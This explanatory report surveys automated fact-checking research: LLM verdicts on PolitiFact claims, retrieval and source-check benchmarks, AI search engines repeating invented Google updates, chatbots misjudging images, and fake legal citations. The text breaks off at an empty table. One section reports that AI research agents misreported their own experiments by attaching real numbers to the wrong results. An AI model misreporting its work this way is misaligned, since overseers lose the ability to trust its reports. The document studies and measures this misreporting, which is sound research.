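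The standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 when answering from memory alone. The scores are low partly because a model gets no credit for answering "False" when PolitiFact chose "Mostly false". Versions that reasoned before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average.

With web search, GPT-4o gained 0.50 and the smaller GPT-4o mini gained 0.35, while two Gemini models did worse than without it. One Gemini model included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the other included none, so they may have barely used the search results.

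The researchers also built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.90. Without the database, it scored 0.27 from memory, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Adding the reported gain from search to 0.27 gives about 0.77 for open search, so the database beat search by about 0.13, compared with 0.63 over memory.

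DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't show that reasoning matters less, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The six summaries closest to a claim included the one for that claim 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict, without weighing any evidence.

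Open search had a similar advantage, since GPT-4o linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Such a database is very useful when a politician repeats an old falsehood, but it has no article on a new claim. The researchers did not test breaking news, where they think models may do worse.

### Giving the model the right evidence

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* separates search from judgement more cleanly. The researchers first gave two Llama 3.1 models passages from a keyword search, then replaced these with the passages that human annotators had linked to each claim. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across four data sets. These are the results for the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters:

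| Data set | Claims | Evidence to search | Accuracy with keyword search | Gain from correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Real claims from fact-checking websites | 32,818 web documents | 71% | 14 points |
| SciFact | Biomedical claims written by experts | 5,183 research abstracts | 47% | 18 points |
| ClimateCheck | Social-media posts about the climate | 394,269 research abstracts | 35% | 15 points |
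| ClimateFEVER | Real claims about the climate | 5,240 Wikipedia pages | 44% | 22 points |

The last two columns come from slightly different keyword searches, so their sum is only approximate. The sum implies that with the correct evidence, the model would still be wrong on about 15% of AVeriTeC claims and about half of ClimateCheck claims. Better search would therefore prevent many errors, but many would remain.

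Search was hardest for ClimateCheck because people on social media don't write like scientists. For example, a post joking that the ice caps are disappearing fast led to an unrelated paper about sea-surface temperature. On this data set, the larger Llama model was 19 points less accurate with search results than with the claim alone. On a sample of 55 ClimateCheck claims, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60% with search results, 69% with the claim alone and 71% with the correct evidence.

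Letting Opus request a second search when it was unsure raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC from 38% to 48%, still far below the 87% it reached with the correct evidence. The same option lowered its accuracy on ClimateCheck from 60% to 56%. Opus requested another search for fewer than a third of the claims in either sample, so it often relied on inadequate evidence.

Systems designed for one kind of claim did not work well on others. Sanctuary, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking contest based on AVeriTeC, judged 70% of SciFact claims correctly but only 37% of ClimateCheck claims. A simple statistical model that used only the words in the claim, without any evidence, scored 60% on ClimateCheck, so it must have learned which words tend to go with which label. A high score on such a data set can therefore overstate how well a system uses evidence.

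The researchers had two Claude models classify 40 of the systems' errors, including some caused by poor search. Both classified 38% of them as mistakes in the answer key or as debatable. Many of the difficult cases were close to the line between "refuted" and "not enough information". For example, one claim stated that carbon dioxide levels had been higher in some earlier eras. The evidence confirmed this but did not address the implied argument that today's warming is natural. The answer key labeled the claim "not enough information", and the model chose "refuted".

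Other claims required several passages, but the search found only one of those passages. Some data sets also had a label for conflicting evidence, which every system handled badly. Even perfect search wouldn't fix these errors, because people would first have to agree on what the labels mean.

### Why some falsehoods take longer to refute

A false story can also be hard to check because of what it asserts. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rates generated misinformation on a five-level scale of verification cost, the effort needed to check all the claims in an article. None of the examples below are from the benchmark. The first two come from the Brandeis stories, and the others are hypothetical.

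| Level | Effort required | Example of a false story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than a minute | Kobe Bryant has returned to the Lakers. |
| 2 | A few public sources | The US economy grew by 10% in the 2024 fiscal year. |
| 3 | Hours of research or specialist reading | A long accident report blamed a part that it had in fact cleared. |
| 4 | An expert or restricted data | A drug company's unpublished trial found liver damage. |
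| 5 | Experts for several claims, some of which nobody may be able to verify | The unpublished trial found liver damage, the company used a flawed laboratory method, and an official warned it in private. |

At the lower levels, one public fact contradicts the story. At level 4, the company's denial wouldn't disprove the story, because the story already implies that the company is hiding the results. A checker would need to see the trial data or talk to someone who has. At level 5, there may be no record of the private conversation.

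Huang and colleagues tried to get seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to invent false articles or distort real ones. GPT-5.2 then rated the results on "verification cost", or how hard they were to check. The average rating ranged from about 2.9 to 4.2 for invented articles and from about 2.6 to 3.7 for distorted ones, depending on the prompting method. Distorted articles are probably easier to check because a real article exists for comparison.

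GPT-5.2 rated the articles from their text alone, so its scores measure how hard an article looks to check, not how long checking took. Some evidence suggests the two are related. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to check the articles with web search, it found insufficient evidence for more of the claims in groups of articles rated harder to check.

The invented articles often combined real institutions with made-up people. Depending on the model, 52% to 90% of the institutions were real, but only 2% to 6% of the contact details were. A checker can quickly confirm that the Federal Reserve exists, but it takes longer to establish that nobody there made a particular statement. Failing to find an official's name in a search also doesn't prove that the person is invented.

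Checking an article was also expensive, averaging about 18 cents compared with 1.5 cents for writing one. Depending on which model wrote the article, checking cost about 4 to 169 times as much as writing. Web searches made up roughly two thirds of the cost of checking. A newsroom could spend less by stopping at the first serious falsehood, but it would then know little about the rest of the article.

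### How an invented Google update gained sources

Evidence from the web can be false as well as missing or irrelevant, and several pages can contain the same falsehood. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes how, in 2025, the search specialist Lily Ray asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the latest news in her field. The answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" to Google Search, but no such update had taken place. Perplexity cited two sources, and Ray recognised both as AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs.

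Ray has a theory about how such inventions spread:

1. A language model writes an article that contains an invented detail. In this case, the name was plausible because Google already had a search feature called Perspectives.
2. Other websites that publish automatically copy or rewrite the article to have something new to post.
3. More automated sites copy those pages.
4. An AI search engine finds several pages that agree and treats the invention as confirmed.

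Ray saw the false answer, the generated sources and later copies on other sites, but she did not trace which site had copied which. When she wrote about the case in 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI search still described the update as real. If someone publishes such an answer, later searches can find it.

A checker like SAFE would have the same problem, because it looks for pages that support a claim but doesn't separately check where those pages got their information. Suppose a checker starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the update happened, and a page reporting the update is four times as likely to exist if it happened as if it didn't. Three independent pages would raise the odds to 16 to 1 (1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4), or about 94%. If two of the pages only copied the third, they add no evidence, and the odds should be 1 to 1, or 50%. A checker that counts all three as independent would still be about 94%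 sure.

The loop can occur even when no other site has copied the false claim. In January 2026, Ray published a made-up article about another Google update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, presented the update as real, although her site was the only source. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it didn't match Google's formal communications.

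Ray's site is well known in her field, so she might have had an advantage. But a BBC journalist got a similar result from a personal site with few visitors, where he had named himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Google and ChatGPT repeated the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Google responded that such errors occur in "data voids", subjects with little reliable material online. It said it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing for them.

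These are a few deliberate tests and one accidental discovery, so they don't show how often contaminated evidence misleads a checker. This is probably less common for subjects that established publishers cover well. According to Stanford, nearly 99% of the sources that OpenAI's models cited for the PolitiFact claims were rated "generally credible". Search Engine Journal reports a New York Times test in which 91% of AI Overviews were accurate, although 56% of the accurate ones linked to pages that did not fully support them.

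### What rules about independent sources could fix

A checker could group pages that appear to share an origin and count each group once. Signs include identical phrases, the same unusual detail, or links that lead back to one article. In the Perspectives case, this could have reduced a collection of blog posts to one unsupported source. The checker could also require confirmation from a first-hand source, such as Google for a Google update. ChatGPT's remark about the pizza story shows that a model can make this kind of check, though ChatGPT repeated the story anyway.

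None of the studies above measured how well such rules work, and there are reasons to expect the rules to miss errors. A language model can rewrite an article so thoroughly that no phrase or link reveals where it came from. Two sites may also publish the same falsehood without copying each other. Models often make the same mistakes, so if both sites asked similar models about recent Google updates, both could receive the same invented answer. Their pages would then not be independent evidence, despite having separate origins.

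Requiring two independent sources would have stopped the pizza story, but it would also reject true claims that only one outlet has reported. This would affect local news most, because a town's only newspaper may be the only source for a council vote. The checker could instead accept a single source from a list of trusted publishers. This would keep out most automated blogs, but someone has to maintain the list, and the checker would repeat any mistake a listed publisher made.

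A checker that requires first-hand confirmation may not get it when a story accuses the organisation that holds the evidence. Google can be trusted to announce its own updates, but a drug company may have reasons not to confirm that its unpublished trial found liver damage. For a story like that, a checker with no other evidence should withhold its verdict. GPT-4o withheld its verdict much less often when it had search results than when it didn't.

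## Checking text against its own source

When a text is based on a known document, as with a summary of a meeting or an answer drawn from a company's manual, a checker can run a source check, comparing each claim with that document instead of searching the web. Such checks are necessary because language models often add things that the document doesn't contain. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 summarisation test by the company Vectara, the latest models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a lower rate, 5.6%.

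### Eleven data sets in one test

LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark for checking claims against source documents. Its test set has 29,320 claims from eleven older data sets, and each claim comes with a document and a human verdict on whether the document supports it. Language models wrote most of the claims, and the errors in the claims occurred naturally rather than being planted.

| Data set | Source of the claims | Claims | Unsupported |
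|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Text generated from supplied passages | 16,371 | 8% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Answers from language models | 1,566 | 76% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 772 | 19% |
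| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles, several sentences long | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 358 | 69% |

A true claim counts as unsupported if the document doesn't back it up. The leaderboard averages each data set's balanced accuracy without weighting by size, so WiCE, with 358 claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, with 16,371.

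### From MiniCheck to decision models

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) introduced the benchmark with ten of these data sets, along with a small checker designed to cut the cost of checking. A biography of 110 to 150 words in the FActScore study contained 26 to 41 claims, so comparing each claim with five documents took 130 to 205 checks. Tang and colleagues report that their checker, which has 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

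One example shows why the task is hard. In an interview, a travel expert accepts that airlines can't control the weather but insists that they can control their labour problems. The summary says that some airlines blame both, "but experts disagree", which is wrong about the weather. To notice the error, a checker has to separate the claims within the sentence and combine remarks from different parts of the conversation.

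The researchers had GPT-4 write training examples that require this skill. For the made-up claim "The museum's oldest painting hangs in Room 4", GPT-4 would write two sentences that support it only when combined, such as "The museum's oldest painting is a portrait of a merchant" and "The portrait of the merchant hangs in Room 4". It would then write one document with both sentences and another with one missing. The documents look almost the same, but only the first supports the claim. A second method starts from real documents and deletes one sentence at a time. GPT-4 also judged whether many of the shortened documents still supported their claims, so the small model may have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes.

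By November 2026, decision models, which return a probability instead of writing text, held the top five places on the leaderboard. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led with 79.5%, followed by Cloudflare's Clef (79.0%), Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev (both 78.7%), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5%). The leaderboard lists sizes for only three of them, each with 27 billion parameters, 35 times the size of the 2024 checker. A version of Nimble with 9 billion parameters scored 77.8%, less than two points below models three times its size.

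In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), these models also cost 0.5% to 10% as much per item as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and answered in 0.22 to 0.62 seconds, compared with 1.6 to 2.6 seconds for GPT-6 Sol. But a model that scores well on source checks may still miss other errors. Jev missed 49% of the errors in one data set of logical inconsistencies and 81% in another.

### GauntletScore's three readers

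GauntletScore combines three unnamed commercial models, which its developers call readers. Readers A and B are decision models, and Reader C is a large general-purpose model. The system splits a claim into parts and asks the readers closed questions about each part. A fixed formula starts at even odds that the claim is supported and adjusts the odds after each answer, limiting how far one answer can move the result.

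Readers A and B check every claim. If both find it supported with high confidence, the system accepts it without using Reader C, which is slower and more expensive. This settled 5,911 claims, or 20% of the test, and the verdict was right for 98.7% of them. The remaining claims also required Reader C.

The system scored 79.51% and nimble-v4-max scored 79.45%, which is a tie given the 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%. Hobbs and Hinson also had Reader C judge a sample of 2,992 claims alone, with one question per claim. Reader C scored 79.6% and the full system scored 80.0% on the same claims, which is another tie. The experiment doesn't show that three readers are more accurate than the best of them. The full system does keep a record of every reader's answers, which a person can inspect when a verdict looks wrong.

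Hobbs and Hinson founded Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore. They keep its code and prompts secret but have released its verdict on every test claim, so others can confirm the score but can't rerun the system. The test labels are public, and any model on the leaderboard may have seen them in training. But the developers stopped changing the system before the test and ran the test only once. The system had scored 79.3% on a fresh batch of development claims, so they probably did not tune it too closely to earlier examples.

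### The same score with different mistakes

Averaged over the eleven data sets, GauntletScore catches 77.2% of unsupported claims and keeps 81.9% of supported ones. Reader A alone catches 66.6% and keeps 89.1%. Their balanced accuracies are less than two points apart (79.5% and 77.9%), but users would easily notice that GauntletScore catches more unsupported claims and rejects more supported ones.

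RAGTruth shows this best because it is so large. The published rates imply these approximate counts:

| RAGTruth | GauntletScore | Reader A |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught (of 1,269) | 1,152 | 1,001 |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 117 | 268 |
| Supported claims flagged (of 15,102) | 2,280 | 1,102 |

GauntletScore catches about 150 more errors, but it also raises almost 1,200 more false alarms, about eight for each extra error caught. A company that publishes drug information might accept that, but a newsroom with one editor probably wouldn't.

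### Why a contradiction needs two readers

GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only if two readers agree on it. To see what such a rule does, suppose two readers each catch 80% of wrong claims and keep 90% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Catch rate | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if either reader objects | 96% | 81% |
| Reject only if both object | 64% | 99% |

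Requiring agreement prevents most false alarms but lets through errors that only one reader has noticed. Compared with Reader C alone, the strictest of the three, GauntletScore kept 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims in the sample and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson defend this choice, arguing that each false alarm takes up an expert's time and teaches people to ignore the checker.

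A claim can also fail without any contradiction, because the benchmark run counted it as supported only if it received the highest verdict, "Confirmed". The rule is therefore consistent with the high number of false alarms on RAGTruth. Requiring "Confirmed" and checking each part of a claim separately probably explain why the system rejects more claims than Reader A or B does alone.

A strict checker can reject claims that the source supports. On WiCE, GauntletScore keeps only 71% of supported claims, while Reader A keeps 88%. In a sample of its errors, GauntletScore had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or left claims unconfirmed because a trivial detail was missing. AI agents read that sample and no person checked their conclusions, but the 71% figure is measured against human labels.

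### Long news articles and expert questions

The system did best, relative to other checkers, on AggreFact-CNN, where a summary of several sentences is often right except for one detail. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while Reader A caught 21. Its balanced accuracy was the highest on the leaderboard, at 76.5% against 70.1% for the next best.

GauntletScore correctly judged 15 summaries that Reader A got wrong, and eight of those depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. Tang and colleagues had found that splitting sentences into smaller claims was unnecessary. The two results are compatible, since a wrong detail is easier to miss in a summary of several sentences than in a single sentence. Reader C also did well on these articles without any splitting, scoring 75.0% on a sample where the full system scored 77.1%. The best system on the leaderboard still missed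 24 of the 57 bad summaries.

On ExpertQA, the leading published systems all scored between 59.0% and 60.6%, where guessing would score 50%. GauntletScore caught 59.5% of the unsupported claims and kept 60.5% of the supported ones. Faulty labels may partly explain why systems from different companies all have similarly low scores, since no checker can reliably reproduce a verdict that doesn't follow from the document. Nobody has shown this for ExpertQA, though, and the questions may simply be hard.

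### Errors left after the check

The formula for remaining errors shows what these rates would mean for a text in which 10% of claims are unsupported. For 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, the results are:

| | GauntletScore | Reader A |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 77 | 67 |
| Errors accepted | 23 | 33 |
| False alarms | 163 | 98 |
| Errors among accepted claims | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Flags that are right | 32% | 40% |

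After GauntletScore's check, about 3% of the accepted claims are still wrong, and only about one in three flagged claims is actually wrong. These figures are only an illustration, because they are based on average rates across very different data sets. GauntletScore's catch rate ranges from 58% on the news summaries to 93% on WiCE, and its keep rate from 61% on ExpertQA to 96% on REVEAL. To predict the results for their own documents, readers would have to measure both rates on a sample of them.

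### RAIM: a panel of small judges

Since GauntletScore sends four claims in five to a large model, it doesn't save much money. Hobbs and Hinson describe a cheaper design called RAIM, by Onofri and Di Pietro (2026), which combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters each. It does this with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each judge a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

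probability = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the judges' outputs, and the regression fits b and the weights w₁ to w₁₀ to examples with known answers. In a majority vote, two judges that almost always agree count as two votes, although the second adds little information. A regression can give the two a combined weight equal to one vote.

This overlap is severe even among the best models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge always did at least as well as the full panel. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

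RAIM uses its judges' outputs to test whether the panel is likely to beat its best member. On eight benchmarks, its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower than a large model's, at about one sixty-fourth of the price. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the keep rate, so if the keep rate were the same, the catch rate would be about 5.8 points lower.

### Passing doubtful claims to a larger model

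Another way to save money is a cascade, which sends a claim to an expensive model only when a cheap model's confidence in its own verdict is low. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested one on 495 claims from the development split of LLM-AggreFact, 45 from each data set. Jev judged every claim first, and GPT-6 Astra then judged those where Jev's confidence was low.

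| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Catch rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 77% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 86% | $8.93 |
| Cascade (30% of claims go to Astra) | 74.1% | 81% | $2.92 |

The balanced accuracies are too close to separate with so few claims. The catch rates of Jev and Astra clearly differ, because Astra is stricter. Astra also kept fewer of the supported claims, 73% against Jev's 82% over all 495 claims. A buyer who compared only balanced accuracy would conclude that Astra, which costs 187 times as much, had no advantage, although it lets through far fewer errors.

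The cascade cost a third as much as Astra, but Jev's confidence may have contributed little to this result. When the researchers sent about the same share of claims to Astra at random, this cost $2.81 and balanced accuracy was 73.4%, again too close to Astra's to tell them apart. Choosing claims by confidence did better than choosing at random for all six shares they tried, by 0.65 to 2.5 points. However, they picked the confidence cut-offs using the same claims they tested on, and the sample is small.

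Jev's confidence is a fairly weak guide to its mistakes. When a right verdict and a wrong one are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jev also gave ten wrong verdicts with complete certainty, and a cascade never passes those claims on.

The larger model also can't correct mistakes it would make itself. Both models missed 24 of the 198 unsupported claims. If their errors were independent, both would have missed only six or seven. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found that language models repeat most of a decision model's confident errors. Even a perfect router that sent Astra exactly the claims Jev got wrong would reach only 82.9%.

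Astra might have done better with more reasoning. The prompt told it not to include reasoning in its reply, and it did no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. Allowing more reasoning with the same prompt made almost no difference. Do Rosario founded CustomGPT.ai, where Atef also works, and the company's product includes claim verification.

Jev could also check only the claims it was most confident about and leave the rest to a person. Among the most confident 35% of claims, it accepted 2.1% of the unsupported ones in that group.

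### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

Even numbers, which a program can compare exactly, can be hard to check against a source. GauntletScore's rule for comparing the numbers in a claim with those in its source rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Such a comparison also misses errors when a number appears in the source but describes something else.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that papers written by AI research agents often misrepresent the work behind them. The study used a benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each ran their own experiments and wrote follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers. GPT-6 Astra judged whether each of the 135 resulting papers honestly described the work behind it, and only 21 passed.

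It would be natural to assume that the agents had invented their results. To find out, the researchers took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for each one in the files the agent had saved. They set aside 45 that weren't results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the right result, 47 existed in the files but belonged to something else, and 6 did not appear in the available files. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed, meaning real numbers attached to the wrong thing. Three examples are:

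| What the paper reports | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different experiment |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The run of the method it was supposed to improve on |
| An overhead of 1.57 times | A line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |

Searching the files for the number can't reveal such mistakes. In the researchers' tests, this check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

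### Tracing a number with ordinary code

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It involves no language model and gives the same verdict every time. For each number, it follows these steps:

1. It collects the words around the number, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that matches the number after rounding, leaving out large dumps of raw data.
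3. It scores how well the words around the number match the words attached to each entry, and keeps the best score.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The program certifies the number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. The score is

n / √(u × c)

where c is the number of different words around the claim, n is how many of them also appear with the entry, and u is the number of different words in the two sets combined. If the claim has 9 words, the entry has 5, and they share 4, then u is 10 and the score is 4/√90, or about 0.42.

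One paper reported that "half-chain entropy" rose to 0.8749. The program found 0.87487 in an entry labelled half_chain_entropy_bits, scored it at 0.38, and certified the number because no decoy scored as high. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The highest-scoring entry was a configuration setting, at 0.11, so the program didn't certify the number. This was consistent with the label a person had given it, which was that the number came from the wrong source.

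The decoys help show whether a match could be a coincidence. If the decoys 0.4581 and 0.4585 match the surrounding words as well as the paper's number, 0.4583, the match is weak evidence that 0.4583 is correct.

### Combining the code with a language model

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number and the three best-matching entries, and asked it whether the number came from the right result. They compared the methods on 129 numbers not used in tuning, 35 of which were unsupported. Precision is the share of accepted numbers that are right, and recall is the keep rate. The catch rates below are calculated from their counts.

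| Method | Numbers accepted | Precision | Recall | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 127 | 74% | 100% | 6% |
| Code | 57 | 89% | 54% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 89% | 97% | 69% |
| Both accept | 52 | 98% | 54% | 97% |

The code and the language model have the same precision, but the code accepts fewer wrong numbers and leaves almost half of the right ones uncertified. The language model accepts nearly every right number, along with 11 of the 35 wrong ones.

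Together, the code and Claude kept errors out much better than either did alone. Claude rejected five of the six wrong numbers that the code had certified, and none of the 51 right ones. Only one wrong number got past both, which is about what we would expect if their errors were independent. Jev and Astra, by contrast, had let the same errors through almost four times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. One wrong number is far too few to establish a rule, and the two checks aren't fully separate, since the code selected the entries that Claude read. Still, the result fits the idea that a second checker helps most when it works differently from the first.

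However, the combined check leaves 43 of the 94 right numbers uncertified. Most of the numbers the code doesn't certify are right, so an uncertified number can't be assumed false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the code certify what it can, then using a language model to sort the rest for human review. Of the uncertified numbers that Claude accepted, 80% were right.

The code can also check every number in a paper, while the benchmark's judge checks only a few. In the 99 papers it finished checking, the code certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 14% of those in Claude Opus 5.5's. Yet the judge had given Opus 5.5 high marks for integrity. Opus may have reported its main results carefully and been less careful with the rest, though the researchers would need more labelled numbers from its papers to confirm this. Judges also differed from each other.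 On a sample of 30 papers, a second judge using Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many as the official one.

### Invented citations in court filings

Misattribution occurs in ordinary business writing too. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message from their own work that credited a lawyer with an appeal decision he had written about but never litigated. The sentence read naturally and went out before anyone checked it.

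Citations to court cases that don't exist keep reaching the courts, though they should be much easier to catch because a lawyer can look up a case by name and number. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database by Damien Charlotin, which in November 2026 listed 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries involving invented or suspect AI content. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal court penalised three lawyers after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious. In March 2026, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 over a citation to a nonexistent case.

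The database contains only cases that someone noticed, so it can't measure the share of filings that include invented citations. In most source-checking failures, a checker reads the evidence and reaches the wrong verdict, but these lawyers had an accurate check available and either didn't run it or didn't act on it. If a lookup catches 99% of invented citations but lawyers run it on only half of their filings, it catches 49.5% overall, assuming invented citations are equally common in both halves. Getting lawyers to run the lookup on every filing would help far more than making it more accurate.

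A lookup can show whether a case exists, but someone has to read the decision to find out whether it supports the point a lawyer cites it for. In September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed a rule that covers both checks. Before anyone submits a filing prepared with generative AI, a person would have to verify its citations, its quotations and the legal authorities it relies on.

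The proposed rule still depends on that person doing the work. A court's filing system could run the lookup automatically on every document, much as the ICLR conference did with its 2026 submissions. ICLR's false alarms suggest that someone would still have to examine each flag before the court penalised anyone.

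## Generated images and video

A picture on social media usually comes with only a caption, so readers can't check it against a source document as they can a summary. Some people now ask a chatbot whether the picture is real. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began to test how well this works. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT, several of Google's Gemini models and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and they asked again after publication. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors.

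### What "real" can mean

Someone who asks whether a picture is real may want to know whether AI made it, whether it shows what its caption says, or whether the claim people draw from it is true. The answers can differ, as three items from the trial show:

| Item | Did AI make it? | Does it show what it seemed to show? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight | Yes | No | Yes, a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window |
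| Video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station | No | No, Grok took it for a missile attack on Tel Aviv | No |
| Manchester City Council notice about a lease | No | Yes | The notice is no evidence for it |

A program that detects AI-generated pictures can fill in only the first of these columns. It would correctly pass the Glasgow video, but the viewer would still believe it showed Tel Aviv. This matters because Full Fact has found that misleading use of genuine material is more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

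The word "fake" can refer to generated video or to real video attributed to the wrong event. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* describes an Alan Turing Institute report of Grok falsely labelling a London police video of a protest as fake, in a claim that drew two million views. Full Fact describes what seems to be the same error more precisely, saying that Grok attributed the video to a different protest in 2020. A detector of AI-generated video couldn't have corrected this error, because Grok had misidentified the event.

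### The window, the Earth and the fire

Full Fact tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the Ryanair picture as genuine. The incident had happened, so news reports about the flight may have made the picture more believable. All three models gave corrected answers after Full Fact published its article.

An AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, fooled Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models. After Full Fact published an article about the picture, Grok and one Gemini model used the article to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still gave wrong information.

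The most elaborate mistake was about the video of the Glasgow fire. ChatGPT matched it to footage that an Israeli news outlet had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv as the location. One Gemini model also dated the video to October 2024, so anyone who used one chatbot to check the other would have become more confident in a false answer.

The models also labeled genuine footage as AI-generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, did so with footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates.

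Many of the corrections depended on Full Fact having already checked the content, much as the models in the PolitiFact experiment could copy a past verdict. A corrected answer could also introduce a new error. One Grok answer included a made-up quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. A later answer corrected this but included the false claim that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

### Why the trial gives no error rate

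Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. The 39 major errors would be a rate of 39% if the models gave 100 answers, but about 2% if they gave 2,000. The questions also covered only claims that Full Fact had chosen to check, so they were probably harder than most questions people ask a chatbot.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had tested the models through the developer interface, which can behave differently from the consumer apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran that retest after the fact checks were public, so it doesn't show what Gemini would have answered before.

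OpenAI's other objection is more serious. The prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the picture or video files. A model that can't open the link has to answer without the picture or video. Some of the 39 errors may therefore reflect missing evidence more than poor judgement, although a careful model would have told the user that it couldn't see the file.

### Three signals a general model could consult

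A chatbot doesn't have to rely on its own impression of a picture. It could call a specialist program and use the result, as HuggingGPT did with its image models. Three kinds of signal are available:

| Signal | What the program looks for | After cropping or compression | If the generator's maker doesn't cooperate | If the program finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic detector | Traces that generators leave in the pixels | The traces may fade | It can still work, but may miss new generators | Weak evidence that the picture is genuine |
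| Watermark | A hidden pattern that the generator added | The pattern often survives mild changes but not heavy cropping | There is no pattern to find | Little, unless most generators add the pattern |
| Signed record of origin | A statement attached to the file | Editing can break the signature, and many websites delete the record | There is no record to find | Almost nothing |

### Forensic detectors and pictures from real circulation

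A forensic detector learns from large collections of photographs and generated pictures. It gives a new picture a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags the picture if the score is above a cut-off such as 0.5. Developers often test detectors on files straight from a generator, which are easier to judge than the compressed copies and screenshots that people share.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Each of the 600 pictures had documentary evidence of AI involvement, such as an admission by its creator or a published investigation.

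| Systems | Catch rate | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
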